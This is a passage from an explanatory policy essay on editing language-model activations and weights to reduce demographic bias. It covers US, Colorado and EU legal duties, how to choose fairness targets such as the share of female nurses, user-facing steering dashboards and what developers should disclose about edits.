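In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget told agencies to write these principles into their contracts and collect documents from vendors, including model cards and acceptable use policies. The order had asked the office to avoid demanding model weights where practicable. A vendor might therefore have to describe an edit without handing over the edited model.

Neither document singles out edits to directions or neurons, but the principles would affect them differently:

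- An edit that stops a model from favouring applicants by race seems compatible with both principles.
- An edit that damages factual knowledge, as Veloso and Schütze's did, could violate the first.
- An edit that strengthens a model's knowledge of prejudice is the most exposed, because the order lists unconscious bias and systemic racism among the concepts it objects to. Sun and colleagues' training sentences about "corporate bias" could fall into this category.

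Disclosure might protect the third kind of edit, since the order permits judgments that users can readily see.

### Colorado and other states

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI, but it replaced that law before it took effect. The new law, signed on May 14, 2026, drops the old law's requirements to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to carry out annual impact assessments (Marmor, Serafino and Sisto, 2026, *Colorado Governor Signs SB 189, Significantly Amending the State's AI Law*). CFO Dive reports that Elon Musk's company xAI had sued over the old law, calling the term "algorithmic discrimination" unconstitutionally vague, and that the new law no longer uses the term.

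The new law therefore doesn't require anyone to edit a model or test it for bias, but companies must document changes to systems that influence decisions about jobs, housing, credit, health care and similar matters. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) defines a "material update" to include changes to model parameters, associated software or default settings that are likely to materially affect the system's output. Developers must notify deployers of these updates within a reasonable time and keep records, including changelogs, for at least three years.

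An edit to the weights fits this definition if it noticeably changes decisions. An edit to activations would probably count as a change to associated software. For example, an employer would need to know if an edit made the model accept many more applicants, as the midpoint edit did with Gemma-3 12B.

An employer who edits a hiring tool for its own use probably remains a deployer. Under the law, modifying a system makes someone a developer only if the change gives the system a new use, and an edited hiring tool is still used for hiring. The employer must also keep records for three years, which may include "documentation of material mitigation changes". A rejected applicant can ask for the system's name and version number, and for a human review where that is commercially reasonable. But if the employer can switch an edit on and off without changing the version number, the applicant won't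 learn whether the edit was on.

This law may impose few duties on developers of general models. It exempts a chatbot if nobody markets or configures it for decisions such as hiring and its usage policy forbids relying on it for such decisions. Even if an employer uses a model for such a decision, the developer has to provide documents only for uses it marketed or agreed to. So the developer, which has the best access to the model, may have no duty to say anything about its bias.

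When a decision breaks Colorado's existing rules against discrimination, the law also has courts divide fault between the developer and the deployer according to how responsible each was. Lathrop GPM's *Colorado Enacts New Law Regulating Automated Decision Making Technology* explains that a developer is liable only if the deployer used the system as the developer intended. A company cannot use a contract to make someone else pay for its own discrimination.

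This is closer to the division the experiments support than a rule that always starts with the deployer. If a vendor supplies a well-tested edit and an employer switches it off, a court could put most of the fault on the employer. If the vendor knew of a gap and offered no remedy, more of the fault could fall on the vendor. Neither case appears in the statute.

The law takes effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's lawsuit delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state attorney general, who alone can enforce its disclosure rules, published draft regulations in October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), Jordan Crenshaw asked on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months to comply after the rules are final. The attorney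 general has promised only to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations." California's privacy rules on automated decisions start the same day, according to Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026).

Other places regulate hiring software more directly. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) reports that Connecticut has barred employers since October 1, 2026 from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims, so an employer there would be unwise to rely on having bought an edited model. In California, by contrast, employment regulations from October 2025 make evidence of bias testing relevant to a claim or a defence, so a careful record of an edit could help. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected group.

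New York City requires an independent bias audit within the year before an employer uses certain automated hiring tools, and violations carry penalties of up to $1,500 each per day. The audit compares selection rates or scores by sex, race and ethnicity. An edit made after the audit could leave the employer with an audit of a system it no longer uses.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Most duties for such a system fall on its *provider*, the company that develops it, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Ma and colleagues see the Act as support for focusing on deployers, but they use that word for anyone who adapts a general model to a particular use. The Act and Colorado's law classify some of the same companies differently:

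| Company | Ma and colleagues | Colorado | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trains a general model | Developer | Developer only if it offers the model for such decisions | Provider of a general-purpose model |
| Builds and sells a hiring tool | Deployer | Developer | Provider of a high-risk system |
| Uses the tool to hire | Deployer | Deployer | Deployer |

The Act focuses on particular uses, as Ma and colleagues recommend, but it places the main duty to correct bias on the company that builds the hiring tool. The employer has to follow that company's instructions, monitor the tool and assign people to oversee it.

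Article 10 of the Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and to take appropriate measures against them. It does not mention activations or neurons. Editing a model could be part of a provider's response to bias, but nothing in the article suggests that an edit would excuse the provider from examining the data.

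#### Using sensitive data to find a direction

To find a race or religion direction, editors need texts labelled by race or religion. EU data protection law forbids processing data that reveals a real person's ethnic origin or religious beliefs, with limited exceptions. Gender is not one of the restricted categories. The AI Act adds an exception for providers of high-risk systems, who may use restricted data where strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must secure the data, keep it from other parties and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

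Providers must also show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not work. This condition could rule out using real people's data for many edits. Karvonen and Marks found their directions with synthetic texts, and Nguyen and Tan used invented applicants. A provider who can do the same does not need the exception, because invented people have no data protection rights.

The exception may matter more for testing. Tests with synthetic applicants can show whether a model responds to a name, but not whether an employer interviews real applicants of different religions at different rates. Nobody can measure that gap without data on the applicants' religion, just as the expert in Mobley's case could not analyse age.

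Ma and colleagues would hold a general model's developer responsible if it could get data from the deployer, but the AI Act's ban on sharing can prevent this. A provider that had collected applicants' ethnic origins under the Act's exception for correcting bias could not pass them to the developer. The provider could probably share the direction, since an average over thousands of people rarely reveals anything about one of them, though the Act does not address this.

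#### When an edit creates new duties

A deployer who edits a high-risk system in the EU becomes its provider if the edit is a "substantial modification". This includes changes that the original provider did not plan for in its assessment and that affect whether the system meets the Act's requirements. An edit that alters accuracy or acceptance rates could qualify. The deployer would then take on the provider's duties, including the technical documentation and the assessment required before use. This is a reason for deployers to ask the provider to make the edit, or for providers to include an optional edit in their original assessment.

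For general-purpose models, the threshold is much higher. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies such a model normally becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Finding and removing a direction takes a tiny fraction of that.

The Act's duties on hiring tools were originally due to start on August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing them until December 2, 2027, at the latest, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that EU bodies reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay implementing the Act. The Commission's proposal would also extend the exception for sensitive data to deployers and to developers of other AI systems and models, where using the data is necessary and proportionate.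 A company that trains a general model could then use real people's data to look for a religion direction if synthetic texts proved inadequate.

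## Who should choose what an edit aims at

The law forbids some edits and requires companies to document others, but it rarely specifies what an edit should aim at. Someone who edits how a model represents nurses has to decide how many of the nurses in its stories should be women. The right number depends on what the stories are for, so measuring the model can't settle it.

### The same nurses under three targets

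In 2024, about 88 percent of registered nurses in the United States were women, according to Data USA, a website that presents government statistics. Suppose a model writes 100 stories about American nurses. The table shows how far four possible results would be from an even split and from the real workforce, in percentage points:

| Women among the 100 nurses | Distance from an even split | Distance from the workforce |
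|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 38 |
| 69 | 19 | 19 |
| 88 | 38 | 0 |
| 100 | 50 | 12 |

A model that makes 88 of every 100 nurses women matches the workforce target exactly but is heavily biased under an equal-split target. Under the workforce target, a model that never writes a male nurse even scores better than one that writes equal numbers of men and women.

Language models often make every worker in an occupation the same gender. In *Generating the Modal Worker*, Van der Linden, Kumar and colleagues (2025) had four commercial models invent more than 1.5 million workers in 41 occupations. In DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium, every worker in the typical occupation had the same gender. The models also invented salaries, and in three of the four, the median pay gap between men and women in the same occupation was zero. In US statistics, men in these occupations earn about $7,600 more. An economist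 simulating the labour market would count the missing gap as an error, but a teacher writing career profiles would probably welcome it.

There are good arguments for matching the workforce and for aiming at an even split. Matching the workforce shows readers who does the job now. But van der Linden and colleagues point out that labour statistics reflect past discrimination, and they cite research in which people who don't see themselves in an occupation are less likely to think it is open to them. That is a reason to prefer an even split in a children's book about jobs.

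The midpoint edit instead aims at a fixed position for the activations, whatever share of female nurses results. That share could match any row of the table, because the later layers may still default to "she" or "he".

Even the neutral point depends on a choice. If the average projection is 4 for texts about women and 1 for texts about men, the midpoint is 2.5. LEACE instead uses the average of all the texts. If 88 percent of them are about women, that average is 0.88 × 4 + 0.12 × 1, or 3.64.

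*Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (Jiang, Keleg and colleagues, 2026) scored models against both an even split and the real distribution. For US occupations, Qwen2.5-7B missed the real shares of men and women by 13 points on average and an even split by 31. Stating the desired shares in the prompt increased the errors to 23 and 41 points, perhaps because a model that writes one story at a time can't keep count. The paper's training method cut the error to 9 points when aimed at the real shares and 6 when aimed at an even split. Since the same method can serve either target, someone has to choose between them.

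Researchers often choose a target without much discussion. Shan and Mueller used an even split as the ideal for race and gender in professions, but used official statistics for education. *Mitigation of Gender and Ethnicity Bias in AI-Generated Stories through Model Explanations* defines equal representation as 12 stories about women and 12 about men for every occupation. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (2026), which had Claude write love stories about nurses, treats a balanced result as preferable but one that matches the real world as acceptable.

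Real-world rates can also be hard to establish. For the share of nurses in same-sex couples, that paper relies on a self-selected survey in which 41.8 percent of male nurses and 12.0 percent of female nurses identified as lesbian, gay or bisexual. It treats these figures as upper limits and cites a Gallup finding that 9.3 percent of Americans identify as LGBTQ+.

Leaving the model alone doesn't avoid the choice, because ordinary training also changes how it treats gender. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 through three stages of training after its initial training. Each stage made the model more likely to write about a woman when the prompt left gender open, and by the end the odds were 3.14 times those of the base model. At that ratio, a model that began with women as half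 its characters would end with about 76 percent. The training text for the first of these stages contained only 7.7 percent more female words than male ones, too few to explain the change, and nobody seems to have decided on it.

An editor also cannot assume which way a model is biased. *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025) tested ten models on 106 occupations and found that all ten wrote a lower share of men than labour statistics or people's stereotypes would suggest. An edit that added women to correct an assumed male default would move these models further from the workforce's actual gender balance.

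### Who counts as a group

An even split also depends on the list of groups. Jiang and colleagues use five racial categories, including "Native Hawaiian or Other Pacific Islander", and set a target of 20 percent for each, although Pacific Islanders make up less than 1 percent of the US population. Merging them with Asian Americans would raise the target for each category to 25 percent. Their list has no Hispanic category, whereas Shan and Mueller's has one but leaves out Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

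Karvonen and Marks edited only the differences between Black and white and between male and female. Their edit also changes the model's activations for an Asian applicant, but only by moving those activations to the midpoint between Black and white along the direction that separates the two. It isn't designed to remove whatever separates texts about Asian people from texts about Black and white people. An employer could therefore report that it had corrected the model for race and still have a tool that treats Asian applicants differently.

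The tests also leave out people outside the usual categories. Van der Linden and colleagues couldn't compare non-binary workers with the real workforce because official statistics don't include them. In *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025), none of 22 models used a neopronoun, such as "xe", unless the prompt contained one. Including more categories can reveal stereotypes that a two-gender test would miss. *When LLMs Imagine People* (2026) let models generate non-binary people and found that the Mistral models favoured creative occupations for them.

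Mixed identities are harder to measure. Van der Linden and colleagues found that fewer than 1 percent of the workers in their audit had more than one racial label, although the prompt allowed it. They compare this with labour statistics implying that about a third of cooks have more than one. But US statistics also count Hispanic people in the racial groups, so much of that third probably consists of Hispanic workers who also reported a race. The models seem to underrepresent mixed-race people, but by less than the comparison suggests.

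### Developers and deployers

A developer can build an edit once, test it for lost knowledge and supply it to every customer, including those with no access to the model's internals. But every customer then gets the same target, whatever the task. In 2024, Google's Gemini image generator produced pictures of people of colour as Nazi soldiers. Google explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people and had failed to account for requests where a range was wrong. A developer also has a commercial reason to choose the target that attracts the least criticism, which may not be the one that serves users best.

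Deployers know what the model is for. A publisher may want half its fictional nurses to be men, while a hospital needs a realistic proportion to plan staff housing. Karvonen and Marks address their advice to deployers, urging those who use models for hiring to test them with realistic prompts and consider an internal edit.

But a deployer who knows the task may not be impartial. A clinic and an insurer may both want a model to estimate a patient's risk, and the insurer may profit from a high estimate. The patient can't see the target either of them chose.

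### A dashboard for users

Chatbots also make assumptions about their users, who are well placed to correct them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, which displays these assumptions and lets the user change them. It runs on LLaMa2Chat-13B, a 2023 model from Meta, and covers age, gender, education and socioeconomic status.

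To find these attributes in the activations, the team had language models write 13,900 conversations with users of known characteristics. They added a sentence such as "I think the gender of this user is" to each conversation and trained linear probes on the activation at the last token of that sentence. The best gender probe was right on 94 percent of the synthetic conversations held back from training. The team had planned a non-binary category but dropped it because the generated conversations confused gender identity with sexual orientation.

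The TalkTuner team trained separate probes for control, using the activation at the end of the user's last message. To change an assumption, TalkTuner adds the control probe's direction to the activations in ten layers while the model replies. The team tested this on 30 questions whose answers might depend on gender, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. GPT-4 correctly identified which reply was meant for a woman and which for a man 93 percent of the time. When the team steered with the reading probes instead, it was right 80 percent of the time, although those probes detected gender slightly better.

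The dashboard beside the chat shows the model's prediction for each attribute and its confidence as a percentage. A user can pin "male" at 100 percent or at zero, and the chatbot then rewrites its answer.

Nineteen people tried TalkTuner while planning an outfit, a trip and an exercise routine. They used a plain chatbot for one task, a chatbot with a display of its assumptions about them for another, and a chatbot with both the display and controls for the third. After six turns, the model's guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78 percent of the time. Averaged over all turns, the guesses were right 70.4 percent of the time for men and 58.6 percent for women. Participants strongly wanted to see the model's assumptions (6.1 on a seven-point scale) and to use the controls (6.0).

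Nearly half of the 19 participants found biased answers by changing the settings. One asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot planned eight days. Three participants got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. A fourth, a woman who also got better answers that way, said it made her sad that the settings that gave better answers didn't match her own profile. Sixteen of the participants were students or researchers, so other users might respond differently.

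The study also gives a reason not to remove every stereotype. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses and would have welcomed conventional advice for men. Chen and colleagues conclude that such users may need control over bias more than its automatic removal, but leave open what to do when a user's preferred bias is bad for society.

A more basic limit of a dashboard is that the person typing is often not the person being judged. If a recruiter asked a chatbot to assess a résumé, TalkTuner would display the chatbot's assumptions about the recruiter, and the applicant would see nothing.

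Later research shows what users might want to control. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) showed 18 ChatGPT users 215 inferences about themselves, which a separate system had drawn from their chat histories, not from ChatGPT's activations. The users' average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. Some wanted to correct mistakes, and others accepted an inference as accurate but wanted to restrict its use. Users on average were fairly comfortable with the chatbot's own company using the inferences (3.75) and much less so with advertisers using them (2.58). A gender slider would let users correct an error but wouldn't keep the information from advertisers.

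Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, tested something close to an opt-out. They put cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration into conversations and then asked for film recommendations. Cues that the user was Black or a child changed the recommendations in all five models tested (7 to 14 billion parameters), while cues that the user was white changed them in none. In three of the models, they also removed the direction associated with a cue. This worked at least as well as telling the model to ignore demographics, an instruction that sometimes increased stereotyping. But for some models and attributes, removing one attribute's influence disturbed another's. An "ignore my age" setting might therefore also change how the chatbot responds to the user's gender.

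*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a fuller version called Latent Mirror, in which users could see what a model has inferred about them over months, suppress an inference, and compare the model's answers with and without it. A company that offered this would also keep a detailed profile of each user, a danger that worried some participants in the TalkTuner study.

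### Affected groups and public bodies

People affected by an edit's errors can spot harms that a developer's tests miss. One participant in Monteiro and colleagues' study felt that an inference about legal records and gender identity was a violation, given the political climate. The inference was accurate, so it would have passed an accuracy test.

Editing research has made little use of such knowledge. Bolukbasi and colleagues asked crowd workers which analogies were stereotyped, but decided for themselves which words could keep their gender. In a larger experiment in participation in 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, had about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on general rules for a chatbot, then trained a model on the result. That model showed less bias on BBQ than one trained on Anthropic's own rules. But the participants were a cross-section of the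 public, so a small minority could be outvoted on every rule, even those that mainly affect its members.

Affected groups also disagree with one another and among themselves. Raising one group's share of fictional doctors, for example, lowers another's. Pan and colleagues designed their steering method for such disagreements, letting each party assign weights to a list of values, but someone still has to write the list. In their climate experiment, a language model labelled questions with 12 candidate values, and a statistical procedure reduced these to four before anyone could assign a weight.

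A legislature or regulator can bind every company, including those that would rather keep a profitable bias, and voters can replace the people who made the rule. But the rule could impose one side of a dispute on everyone. In the 2025 order on federal AI purchases, the government objects to the concept of systemic racism, and a rule that required models to endorse the concept would be just as contested. The risk is greater with religion because a government could order every model in the country to favour the majority's faith.

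These objections are a reason to divide the choice among several parties. Public rules are most useful where an error could deprive somebody of a job or medical treatment, and they can require equal treatment there without setting the share of fictional nurses who are women. Developers could offer tested edits with stated targets, and deployers could consult the people affected before picking the edit that suits the task. Users should be able to correct what a model assumes about them, but this does not entitle them to change how it judges other people.

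### What a developer should publish

Nobody can see a target in a single answer. A reader who asks for one story gets one nurse, and only someone who generates hundreds can estimate the share of women. Even then, the share doesn't reveal whether it came from an edit, the original training text or a hidden prompt. A developer that edits a category should therefore publish:

- the target, the reason for it and the groups it leaves out
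- the method, including the source texts, the layers changed and the strength of the edit
- accuracy on facts about the category, before and after the edit
- effects on other groups and on overall results, such as the share of applicants accepted

Developers also need to explain their tests. Veloso and Schütze warn against comparing results across benchmarks, because similar-looking scores can mean different things. Choosing the unrelated completion more often in StereoSet is a sign of damage, but choosing the neutral word in their own benchmark is often a good answer. If a developer reported only "more neutral answers", readers couldn't tell which of these had happened.

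Anthropic's 2024 experiments on Claude 3 Sonnet come close to this standard. Anthropic reported which features it steered, how strongly, how much general accuracy fell and how other kinds of bias changed as a side effect. But this was research and didn't document an edit to a product. Developers often publish bias scores for new models, but these measure the finished model and don't show whether anyone edited a category or with what aim. Google gave an account of its image generator only after the public had seen the pictures.

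### Using an edit to strengthen a prejudice

Anyone can strengthen an association using the same direction that a researcher uses to weaken it. A company could make a model harsher towards one religion while advertising it as neutral. Such an edit could be harder to discover than a biased prompt because it leaves no written instruction. The model's explanations might not reveal it either, since models in the hiring and medical experiments never gave race as a reason.

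Anyone who holds a model's weights can make such an edit, and can also remove a correction that the developer made. Once the weights are public, the developer can't recall them. Keeping them private means that only the developer, its staff and anyone who steals the file can edit the model, but it also prevents outsiders from checking what the developer has done.

A developer can publish a digital fingerprint of the original model file, which lets customers detect any change to the weights. The fingerprint won't reveal an edit that separate software applies while the model runs. An auditor can look for that kind of edit by testing many cases that are identical except for the name or religion, provided the audit uses the same system and settings as the real decisions.
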